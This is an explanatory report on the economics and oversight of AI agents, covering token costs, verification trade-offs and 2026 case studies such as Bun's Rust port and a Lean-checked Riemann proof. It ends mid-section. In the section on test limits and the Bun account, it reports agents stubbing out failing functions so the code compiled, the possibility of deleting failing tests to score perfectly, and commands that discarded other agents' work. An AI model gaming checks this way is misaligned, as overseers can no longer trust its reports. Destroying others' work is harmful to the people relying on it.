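# AI agents and work that used to be too slow or expensive to do: economics and oversight

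## What work was left undone, and what has changed?

Much useful work never gets done because paying someone to do it would cost more than the result is worth. AI agents have made some of that work cheap enough to do. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human input between steps. Economists and business people argue about how much new work will follow and what will happen to the people already paid to do similar work. AI safety researchers worry that agents can produce far more than anyone has time to read.

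### Work that people skip

Reading a supplier contract carefully can take an expert an hour or more, and negotiating it takes longer, so large companies save their experts for the large contracts. Walmart buys from more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them have signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, hiring enough buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost Walmart more than it gained. Walmart instead used a negotiating chatbot made by Pactum. Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand told Fortune (2021) that the average Fortune 500 company has $240 million locked in poor deals of this kind. Rand has a product to sell, but a large total is plausible because there are thousands of these contracts, each too small to justify an expert's afternoon.

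Software companies keep lists of minor faults that never become a priority, such as a button in the wrong place or a report that breaks on one odd date. A developer could fix many of them in an afternoon, but could spend the same afternoon on something that customers pay for. Small tools go unbuilt for the same reason. *The Efficiency Paradox* (Osmani, 2025) gives the example of a dashboard that would make one team 10% more efficient and would take a week to build. In a team of five, a 10% gain frees half a person's time, so the team would recover the week of work in two weeks. The dashboard stays unbuilt because every developer who could build it has something more valuable to do. The cost that holds work back is therefore the value of whatever else the developer would have done, which is often more than a wage.

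Published research contains more calculations than anyone will ever recheck by hand. Rechecking a social science paper requires obtaining the data and code, getting the code to run, and comparing its output with the printed tables. *PaperRepro* (2026), which presents a system to automate this, cites two manual efforts. One needed 347 researchers to reproduce 110 papers, and the other took more than five years to cover 100 psychology studies. In mathematics, specialists may already know of the errors. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that mathematicians are used to errors in published papers but rarely correct them in public, so the corrections remain folklore among specialists.

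### How agents work and what they cost

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make it an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that gives it tools, for example a search engine, a company's files or a computer's command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model then produces its next step. An agent fixing a software bug might search the code, edit a file, run the tests, find that one fails and edit the file again, all before a person looks at the work.

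The length of job that agents can manage has grown quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, wrote that agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That figure is already old. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the AI company's product page for its most capable generally available model, the model can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of other agents, sometimes more than a thousand. (The two figures measure different things. The first is the time a person would need for the task; the second is the time the agent spends running, in Anthropic's own tests.)

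Developers mostly pay for this work by the token, the small unit of text in which AI companies measure and price what a model does. Anthropic puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The customer pays one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5, the model the company recommends for most office work and coding, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The same page works out the bill for a one-hour coding session:

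- 50,000 input tokens cost $0.20.
- 15,000 output tokens (about 11,000 words) cost $0.30.
- The computer on which the agent runs costs $0.08 for the hour.

The total is 58 cents, and a programmer's hour costs many times as much in any rich country.

That example is a light one, though. In long jobs, the input cost grows faster than the number of steps, because the model does not remember earlier steps by itself and the program has to send it the whole history again each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the history is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has processed 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or 5.05 million in total. That would cost about $20 at the Opus 5.5 input price, and twice as many steps would cost roughly four times as much. To reduce this cost, Anthropic stores the history it has already processed and charges a twentieth of the normal input price for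 reading it back, which brings the input cost of the same 100 steps down to about $1.50.

Other customers pay a flat fee. In June 2026 OpenAI sold access to its GPT-5.5 Pro model through a $200-a-month plan, Gizmodo reported, while developers who used GPT-5.5 in their own programs paid by the token. With a flat fee, an extra task costs users nothing until they reach the plan's limits, so they can very easily try things that may not be worth much.

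AI prices have fallen fast. In October 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1, nearly four times the price of the more capable Opus 5.5 a year later. Total bills have still gone up. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Semafor that most of the increase comes from coding agents, and that he expects spending to jump again as workers build AI tools for other kinds of work.

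Agents also differ from employees in how many a company can have at once. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, so its owner can run copies on many computers at once, each working on its own task at any hour. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a labour market in which agents can hold several jobs at once, pick up skills quickly and have no minimum wage. Because the customer pays by the token, a thousand copies working for one hour cost about as much as one copy working for a thousand hours. No law firm can hire a thousand lawyers for an hour on those terms. The main limits on agents are the supply of computer chips and the caps that AI companies put on each customer's use.

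### What cheap checking has found so far

Checking research papers is one skipped task that has become much cheaper. Anthropic estimates that a typical research paper in PDF form is about 125,000 tokens, so Opus 5.5 can read one for 50 cents, or for 25 cents if the customer accepts a slower service that handles requests in batches. At the batch price, reading 2,500 papers once costs about $625. Reading is the cheap part of checking, and the model's written analysis costs extra.

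In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used an older OpenAI model to check many papers from leading AI conferences and one journal. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second copy checked the list for false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, most of them minor. The researchers checked 316 of these themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the system caught 60% of them.

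Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an AI system over the published data and code of 4,452 articles from five journals. By comparison, the 347 researchers who did this kind of work by hand covered 110 papers. The system flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, but a discrepancy can be as small as a rounding slip, so a flagged article's conclusions may still be right.

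The quality of such checks varies widely. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers in areas he knew. It flagged mistakes in five, and he checked and confirmed all five himself. A much larger audit, which used Opus 5.5 to list 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers, went badly. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked the computational astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of them. Torrey judged that the first item on the list was not an error, because the paper's claim, though perhaps generous, had evidence behind it. Durrett complains that people ended up spending their time correcting the AI's mistakes. A few items are not enough to estimate the error rate of the whole list, but his complaint would stand even if most of the 872 were sound, because a reader cannot tell which ones to trust without redoing the work.

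Machine checkers are improving quickly on tests where the right answer is known. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that in July 2026 one model caught 99% of errors in test papers with a single error each. Eighteen months earlier, the best models caught about 30% of errors in policy research. The lowest price at which a model could catch half the errors fell about ninetyfold in a year.

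### Replacing people, helping them, and doing what nobody did

A company might have 10,000 supplier contracts and a lawyer who reads the hundred largest. It could use an agent as a substitute for the lawyer, to do the reading that the lawyer was already paid to do. It could also use an agent to assist the lawyer by marking suspicious clauses, so that each contract takes one hour instead of three. Or it could have an agent read the other 9,900 contracts, which nobody was reading.

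A task is newly viable when its value (*v*) is less than the cost of having a person do it (*h*) but more than the full cost of having an agent do it, including checking (*a*), so that *a* < *v* < *h*. Reading the small contracts is one such task. Suppose that reading one contract saves the company $80 on average. A lawyer's time for it costs $300, so the company leaves it unread. If the agent's run and a quick look at its findings cost $15 together, the company gains $65 by having the agent read it. Nobody loses a job as a result, because the company wasn't paying anyone to read that contract.

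In practice, one case can lead to another. A lawyer who saves two hours on each large contract may spend them on small ones, so that assistance leads to new work. Or the company may decide that it needs fewer lawyers, so that assistance becomes substitution after a delay. An AI company's billing records don't show which happened, because an agent uses the same number of tokens to read a contract whether or not a person used to read it. Measuring how much new work agents add requires finding out what customers would have done without them.

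### Too expensive and too slow

Other work stays undone because the result would come too late to matter. The company with 10,000 contracts may find that many of them renew automatically each year unless it objects beforehand. Reading them all at half an hour each would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. The company might happily pay for the answer this month, but most of the contracts will have renewed at least twice by the time one person finishes, when the answer is no longer useful.

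A task is too expensive when the result is worth less than the work costs, however soon it arrives. It is too slow when a prompt result would be worth the money but people can't finish before it loses its value. The two are hard to separate with human workers, because a manager can often pay for speed by adding staff, until finding and training them takes longer than the deadline allows. With agents, speed depends less on spending. Five hundred copies could go through the 10,000 contracts in ten hours, even if each were no faster than a person, and the tokens would cost about the same as for one copy working for months. Some trade-off between money and time remains, since Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast, and half price for work that can wait.

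Running extra copies of an agent doesn't speed up a job that has to wait on the outside world. Walmart's chatbot still waits for a human supplier to answer. The psychologists who repeated 100 studies had to recruit new participants and run the experiments again, so an agent could have shortened only the paperwork and the analysis. Agents are better suited to rechecking the 110 social science papers, which meant rerunning existing code on existing data.

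Agents are also making some of the backlogs longer. Anyone who checks research papers by hand falls further behind each year as more are written. Submissions to ICLR, one of the main AI conferences, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, as Bianchi and colleagues note, and *PaperRepro* says AI has sped up the production of papers.

### The claim in its popular form

Aaron Levie's December essay *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work* (2025) is a well-known statement of the hopeful view. The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons found that more efficient use of coal raised demand for it, and Levie expects the same of office work. He argues that companies weighing the return on an investment think too much about the return, when the real gain comes from making the investment smaller. He describes a services firm of ten people that has never had its own software, because building and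 maintaining an app would have taken several people. Now one employee can make a prototype in a few days. Levie predicts that demand will rise tenfold or a hundredfold in many areas of work, and that most AI tokens will go to "things we don't even do today as workers". The programmer Willison (2025) quoted that passage on his blog. Osmani wrote his article as a reply to Levie, so his agreement is not independent support.

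Levie relies on historical evidence. Computer makers counted their machines in the hundreds in the early mainframe era and in the millions by the early days of the PC. Marketing jobs in the United States grew from a few hundred thousand in the 1970s to the low millions today, although technology made each marketer far more productive. The computer figures support the uncontroversial point that people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. The marketing figures bear more directly on jobs, but Levie says they are a rough estimate from an AI, and he doesn't adjust for the growth of the American workforce over that period. He offers no data on what companies use agents for.

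He also has a commercial interest in the argument. Box offers AI for reviewing and approving contracts, as The Star's *How 1 tech company created 13 new types of jobs* (2026) reports, and unreviewed contracts are one of the essay's examples of work that agents will take on. He may still be right, but his claims need separate tests, because agents could do an enormous amount of work that nobody did before and people could still lose jobs to them. Levie thinks people will keep their jobs because agents need management, oversight and a lot of context, so his argument depends on how long that need lasts.

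Lower costs also raise safety questions, because cost has always limited harmful work as well as useful work. Bengio and colleagues already describe criminals using AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail. Human checking also doesn't get cheaper as fast as the work being checked, so as agents get cheaper, there will probably be more finished work that no person has looked at.

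## Which tasks become worth doing when agents are cheap?

A newly viable task has a value (*v*) above an agent's full cost (*a*) but below the cost of a person's time. The token bill is often a small part of the agent's cost, which has four parts:

*a* = specification + execution + verification + expected loss from missed errors

Specification cost is the human time spent telling the agent what is wanted and giving it context. Execution cost is the price of the computing. Verification cost is the cost of checking whether the finished work is good enough to use. Expected loss is the chance that a mistake gets through, multiplied by the damage it does.

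### A contract that nobody reads

Suppose a lawyer who charges $100 an hour needs two hours to read a small supplier contract. Reading one saves the company $40 on average, because most contracts are fine and only a few contain an expensive clause. The company would lose an average of $160 on each contract the lawyer read, so nobody reads them.

An agent costs $2 to run on each contract and $3 to instruct. If a lawyer then checks every result at $100 each, the total is $105 per contract. That is about half the price of having the lawyer read the contract, but still too much for work worth $40. Thompson (2026) writes in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that firms will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person. That test suits work that a company already pays someone to do. For work that nobody does, the agent has to meet the harder test of costing less than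 the result is worth.

Suppose instead that the lawyer checks a random 15% of the results. Checking then costs an average of $15 per contract and the total cost falls to $20, but some mistakes get through. If the agent makes a mistake in 5% of contracts and the lawyer catches every mistake in the ones they check, 4.25% of all contracts (5% of the unchecked 85%) contain an unnoticed mistake. If each missed mistake costs $100, the average loss is $4.25 per contract and the work is worth doing, with $15.75 to spare. If each costs $1,000, the average loss is $42.50 and the company should leave the contracts unread. The work breaks even when a missed mistake costs about $470.

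| Share of results checked | Instructing and running | Checking | Total if a mistake costs $100 | Total if a mistake costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | $0 | $10 | $55 |
| 15% | $5 | $15 | $24.25 | $62.50 |
| All | $5 | $100 | $105 | $105 |

With these numbers, the company does best by checking nothing. A check costs $100 and has a 5% chance of catching a mistake, so it pays for itself only if a mistake costs more than $2,000. But the company can't know the error rate is 5% unless somebody has checked a sample, and the rate may change when a new kind of contract comes in.

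Random checks are also inefficient. If the agent could flag for checking the 15% of contracts it was most likely to have got wrong, and those contained 80% of the mistakes, only 1% of contracts would contain an unnoticed mistake. Even if each mistake cost $1,000, the total cost would be $30, so the work would pay.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the same choice formally. A worker decides whether to delegate a task to an AI and how much effort to put into checking, and must redo the task whenever a check finds a mistake. (Redoing would add an average of $1.50 per contract to the example with 15% checking.) Small changes in the worker's or the AI's ability can abruptly switch the worker from doing the task to delegating it, or from checking the results to not checking them. The contract example has a similar threshold. With $1,000 mistakes and 15% checking, the company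 would leave all the contracts unread at a 5% error rate, but at 2% the total cost per contract falls to $37 and the agent is worth running on all of them.

Cheaper tokens would make much less difference here, because the company would save only $2 a contract even if the agent ran for free. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automating work will keep getting cheaper while slow feedback and scarce expertise make the work more expensive to verify, and that companies will therefore be tempted to skip verification.

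### Why long tasks gain most

Agents make more difference on tasks that would take a person many steps. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang et al., 2026) explains why with a simple model that compares an agent with a chatbot that finds information and leaves the rest to the user. With either one, a task of *n* steps costs *f* + *mn*, where *f* is a fixed cost per task and *m* is the cost of each step.

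The agent has the higher fixed cost, because the user has to describe the whole job at the start and review it at the end. It has the lower cost per step, because the user no longer carries out the steps. If *f₁* and *m₁* are the chatbot's costs and *f₂* and *m₂* are the agent's, the two cost the same when

*f₁* + *m₁n* = *f₂* + *m₂n*, which gives *n* = (*f₂* − *f₁*) / (*m₁* − *m₂*).

The chatbot is cheaper for tasks shorter than the break-even length. Each step beyond that length adds *m₁* − *m₂* to the agent's advantage, so the longest tasks gain most from using an agent.

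In the authors' numerical example, the chatbot has a fixed cost of 1 and costs 17 per step, while the agent has a fixed cost of 18 and costs 1 per step. The user has a budget of 87 and four possible tasks:

| Steps | Value | Cost with chatbot | Cost with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| 3 | 70 | 52 | 21 |
| 10 | 200 | 171 | 28 |

With only the chatbot, the user does best to choose the two-step and three-step tasks, which use up the budget and are worth 120 together. The ten-step task is worth more than it costs, but it exceeds the budget. With the agent, the user can do all four tasks for 87, and together they are worth 340. The user still does the one-step task with the chatbot, but it now fits because the agent has freed up some of the budget. A limited budget holds work back here, much as it did for Osmani's dashboard, which the developers didn't build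 because they were busy with something better.

Yang and colleagues measured these costs using data from Perplexity, an AI search company. They found 10,000 cases where the same customer gave nearly identical requests to both Search (Perplexity's chatbot) and Computer (its agent). They estimated that the work cost $2.05 per step for a person using Search and $0.16 per step with the agent, and that each extra step widened the gap by $1.94. Computing cost $4 to $10 per task for the agent and 5 cents for Search, but the agent saved human time worth far more than the difference.

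The researchers, however, estimated how long people would take instead of timing them. They assigned a number of minutes to each action the agent took (5 for a command typed into a terminal, 15 for writing a new file) and assumed that a person would have to take the same actions. A long agent session therefore produces a long human estimate almost automatically, so part of the result comes from the method itself. The researchers tested this assumption and found that the agent stayed cheaper on average even if their human times were 16 times too high. They also had a language model estimate the human time from the request alone, and its estimates averaged 227 minutes a task, against 269 by the original method. Perplexity has an interest in the result, and Yang works there, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's notice of a talk on the study (2026).

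A bigger problem for long tasks is that the researchers allowed a fixed 10 minutes of human time for instructing the agent and reviewing its work. The agent stayed cheaper on average until that figure reached 260 minutes, so the conclusion probably holds for tasks like those in the sample, but it may not hold for much longer ones. If reviewers have to read everything the agent produces, the cost of checking rises with each step, and the agent's advantage grows more slowly or not at all.

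Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being right, an agent would get a 10-step task right 90% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Agents repair many of their own mistakes, for example by running tests, so the real decline is slower. The best candidates are long tasks whose results are easy to check, such as a large program with a thorough set of tests. A long legal opinion is a much worse candidate, because an expert may have to read all of it.

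The Perplexity data isn't enough to determine which tasks are worth doing, because the researchers could see the cost of the work but not its value to the customer.

### What agent work costs in 2026

The average price that American businesses pay for AI tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents per million. This average covers all the models they use and comes from *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* by Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Part of the fall came from price cuts. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $1 to 20 cents per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. The rest came from customers switching to cheaper models, as Roytburg (2026) explains in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Ramp's figure combines the two,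 so it doesn't show how much cheaper any particular model became.

PYMNTS reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimates the price of a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about ten each year. The price of an individual model can still rise. Willison noted that Google launched two of its Gemini 4 models at $2 per million input tokens and scheduled an increase to $4 for December 1.

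The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a task. The Decoder, a technology news site, compares token prices to petrol prices, which aren't enough to work out the cost of driving from Berlin to Munich. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 87 cents. Counting output alone, DeepSeek's model is cheaper for a given job unless it needs more than about 34 times as many tokens as GPT-5.5. It could also lose its price advantage by making more mistakes, because mistakes cost money to find and even more if they are missed.

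Agents have increased the number of tokens used per task because they reason at length, look things up repeatedly and reread a growing history at every step. *Why your AI bill tripled while token prices fell 75%*, a blog post by the software company Elastic, describes this mechanism. The figures in the title, which are illustrative and not measured, imply a twelvefold increase in tokens.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, because companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents. Spending figures alone don't show how much of the increase comes from additional tasks and how much from using more tokens per task.

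A customer who pays by the token also pays for failed attempts. If a $2 run succeeds half the time, each success costs $4 on average, plus the cost of checking which runs failed. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like business customers to pay only for completed work. OpenAI would then bear the cost of failed runs, but someone would still have to decide whether the work was complete.

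### Computing bills larger than salaries

Some companies already spend more on computing than on the people who use it. Bryan Catanzaro, who runs a deep learning group at the chipmaker Nvidia, said his team's computing costs are "far beyond the costs of the employees" (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them*). His team is not typical, since deep learning research needs a lot of computing anyway. A software engineer in Stockholm said he probably spends more than his salary on Claude, Anthropic's AI. The chief executive of the start-up Mercor said tokens for internal agents cost more than the staff (Bellan, 2026, *'AI-pilled' firms spend $7,500 per employee each month on AI*).

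These cases are rare. The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* reports that the top 1% of American firms in Ramp's data spent that amount on AI in June 2026. The top 10% spent $611 and the median firm spent $11.38, enough for about seven minutes of the hypothetical lawyer's time. By August, the top figure had fallen to $7,205. Ramp's economist thinks summer holidays, lower prices and cheaper models may explain some of the fall.

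A large bill for agents can be worth paying. An engineer who earns $15,000 a month and spends $20,000 on agents is a bargain if the result would otherwise have taken four engineers and the company wanted that much work done. But in early 2026 some companies rewarded token use for its own sake. Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026) describes how Amazon ranked employees by how many tokens they used and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews. Employees who gain status by using tokens, and don't pay for them, will run agents on tasks worth less than the tokens cost, so high spending is weak evidence that the work was worth doing.

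Companies have since started to control the cost. Amazon and Meta dropped their rankings. Uber's engineers had used up its entire 2026 AI budget by April. After a senior executive said the productivity gains weren't clear enough to justify the cost, the company capped AI spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Other firms now steer employees to mid-priced models by default, according to Ramp.

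### When volume matters

Setup cost also affects which tasks are worth doing. If setting up an agent costs *F* and the company uses it on *N* tasks, setup adds *F*/*N* to the cost of each task. If each task is worth *v* and costs *a* to run, the work is profitable only if *N* is greater than *F* / (*v* − *a*).

Suppose the company in the contract example has to spend $20,000 on connecting the agent to its files and testing it. With 15% checking and mistakes that cost $100 each, it gains $15.75 per contract, so it needs about 1,270 contracts to recover the money. A company with 10,000 contracts would come out $137,500 ahead, while one with the same lawyers, agent and kind of contract but only 500 contracts would lose about $12,000.

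Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AI and Scale* that set-up costs explain much about where automation pays. They studied computer vision, software that interprets images. A general vision model often needs fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, before it is accurate enough to use. That training costs the same whether a company runs the model on a thousand images or a billion.

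The researchers used a fine-tuning experiment to estimate these costs and fed them into a model of the American economy. Differences in scale accounted for about 63% of the variation in AI's advantage across tasks. An earlier draft put the share at about three quarters, so the figure depends on how they modelled it. They project that by 2035 this kind of automation will reach 23% of firms, which employ 60% of workers. MIT Sloan's summary, *Scale makes firms' automation efforts worth the investment*, explains that AI has to be cheaper than a person and the task has to come up often enough to spread the up-front cost, which favours large companies.

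General-purpose agents weaken this finding for a lot of office work. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that when every firm that does a task can share one AI service or agent, the development cost is spread over all of them. Anthropic pays to train Claude, and a customer with a single contract can use it for the price of the tokens. The customer still has to explain the job, but that may not take long. In the Perplexity data, the median user typed 652 characters, or about a hundred words, over a whole agent session. For a one-off job that the user can also check, writing these instructions may be most of the set-up work.

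Fixed costs return when a company builds an agent into its regular operations, because someone has to connect it to the company's systems, test it and maintain it. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* advises companies to look for high-volume work and reusable agents. It gives the example of an agent that helps 2,500 new customers a year get started, at a cost of $10,000 to $15,000, or $4 to $6 per customer. A firm with 50 new customers a year would have far less reason to build one.

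Checking has a fixed cost too, because the sample needed to estimate an agent's error rate hardly depends on how much work the agent does. If the lawyer checked 300 contracts and found 15 mistakes, the company could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 3% and 8%. Those checks would cost $30,000, which is $3 per contract if the agent reads 10,000 contracts but $60 if it reads 500. The $60 is more than the $40 that reading a contract saves. The small company can therefore afford to run the agent but not to measure its error rate, so it has to rely on someone else's tests or take the risk.

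## Which large projects have agents made practical?

Agents are best suited to long tasks whose results are easy to check, and the largest agent projects of 2026 mostly fit that description. In two, agents translated whole programs into another programming language. In a third, a mathematician and an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Computers did most of the checking, because there was far too much for anyone to read.

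### Translating Bun in 11 days

Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves when the program no longer needs it. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same piece twice, it can crash. Bun had many bugs of both kinds. The language Rust prevents most of them because its compiler, which turns code into a program the computer can run, rejects code that mishandles memory.

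In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code into Rust, during which they could not have fixed other bugs or added features. "We never would've done that," he writes. In May 2026 he had copies of Claude do it in 11 days. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or $55,000 for each of the three years of engineering work it replaced, much less than an experienced programmer earns in San Francisco. About 92% of the tokens were stored text that the agents reread. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking good.

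He first spent three hours with Claude working out how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the answers into a guide for the other copies. He then tried the procedure on 3 of the 1,448 files. At peak, 64 copies ran in 16 teams of four. In each team, one copy wrote code, two reviewed it for faults, and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code without the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong.

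Two minutes into the full run, some agents used commands that discarded other agents' unsaved work, so Sumner banned those commands. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong, instead of correcting the code by hand.

The compiler then listed about 16,000 errors, with the location of each in the code, and the agents worked through them. Next they turned to Bun's tests, which are short programs that each run part of the software and compare the result with the right answer. Bun has about 60,000 tests, which make more than a million comparisons in total. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. For each failure, the agents proposed a fix and ran the test again. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

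Sumner accepted the new code once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and chip, and he had checked that the agents had not skipped any tests. He also read much of the Rust alongside the Zig, but the change added about a million lines, far more than he could read in the time he had. The result seems good. The new version fixes 128 bugs, and in one demonstration its memory use levelled off at about 0.6 gigabytes, while the old version's had reached 6.7 gigabytes and was still climbing.

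### GitHub's slower rewrite

GitHub, which hosts code for software developers, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Unlike Sumner, who had replaced everything at once, GitHub connected the new code to the old and replaced one piece at a time, so it could keep releasing new versions.

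Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that the work would have taken a whole team a year or two, whereas one developer did most of it in a few months. According to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), the headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. That sum leaves out the main developer's pay and the time colleagues spent reviewing the changes.

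GitHub checked the code with both automated tests and human reviewers. The code arrived in 128 batches averaging more than 6,000 lines each, at a rate of about 11,000 lines per working day. Nobody reads code carefully at that speed, so GitHub probably relied on its tests to check most of the details.

Translating programs is an unusually good job for agents. The old program already defines what the new one should do, which leaves little to specify, and its tests make the result easier to check. A program written from scratch has neither at the start. OpenAI describes a project in which three engineers and its Codex agent wrote about a million lines of a new program in five months. That is 15 months of engineers' time, compared with 11 days of Sumner's for a similar number of lines. OpenAI's team used an older model, which accounts for some of the gap, but the engineers also had to decide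 what to build.

### A proof of 17 million lines

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line, apart from some that mathematicians already understand. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis implies a limit on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value.

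On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published it only in Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People usually leave out most of the steps in a proof because they are obvious and tedious. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof has about 17 million lines of Lean and that the versions in ordinary mathematical prose came to more than 250,000 pages.

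Nobody knows what proving the Riemann hypothesis would have cost without AI, since mathematicians had been trying for 167 years. A week before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus put a solution at around 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The cost with AI is also unknown. The blog Grey Enlightenment (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing he used.

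According to the timeline in Alpöge's announcement, the work took about six weeks, although he and Claude had been doing mathematics together for months. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together on a simpler problem, and he steered Claude towards a similar setting for the actual problem. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, including parts that drew on areas Alpöge had not mastered, and Alpöge released the proof before he fully understood it.

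Other people could still check the proof. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which tests each step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Programmers have also written separate kernels, so a fault in one is unlikely to be in the others. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of these accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Reading the proof at one line a second for eight hours a day would take a person about 600 days. Rubinstein repeated the main checks on his university's computers and found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Lean's community certified the proof the day after its release.

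Automatic checks also made the proof easy to improve. Anyone could propose a shorter version of some part, and a computer could confirm that the whole still proved the same theorem. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) counts more than 6,000 accepted changes in a week, with up to 460 in an hour. Volunteers cut the proof to 13.7 million lines. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewrite whose shortest edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. It also passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

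Even the short edition does little to help people understand the argument. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation for mathematicians with the help of three AI systems. His draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen statements it did not prove.

### What tests miss

A program that passes its tests can still fail in situations the tests don't cover. Bun's users found 19 new faults after the translation, and the team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line added a file to a list as part of a check that the addition had worked. Rust's compiler removes checks of that type from the version that users receive, so it also removed the step that added the file. Live page updates then failed in some projects, although they still worked in the version that Bun's developers used for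 debugging.

Another fault arose because an agent had put in 64 as a temporary value where the original program used 2,048, and left a note to replace it later. As a result, Bun could handle only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some users' projects were big enough to reach the lower limit. The people who wrote the tests had no reason to try so many files, because the old version handled them.

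Agents can also satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner told them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones, which still compiled. Sumner noticed the problem and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. He also checked that the agents had run all the tests, because an agent could get a perfect score by deleting the ones that failed.

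Rust's compiler checks memory safety, but programmers can mark code as "unsafe", which lets it do things that the compiler cannot verify. *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) reports 13,365 such blocks in the translated code and calls the port a cautionary tale about what passing tests proves. By Sumner's count, the blocks hold about 4% of the code, and most are a single line. Some are unavoidable because Bun uses libraries written in older languages. The translation was still an improvement, because the Zig code that the agents replaced had no compiler guarantee of memory safety anywhere.

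### What a proof checker misses

A proof checker is much stricter than a set of tests, because a theorem covers every case. But the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that this statement is the one the mathematician intended.

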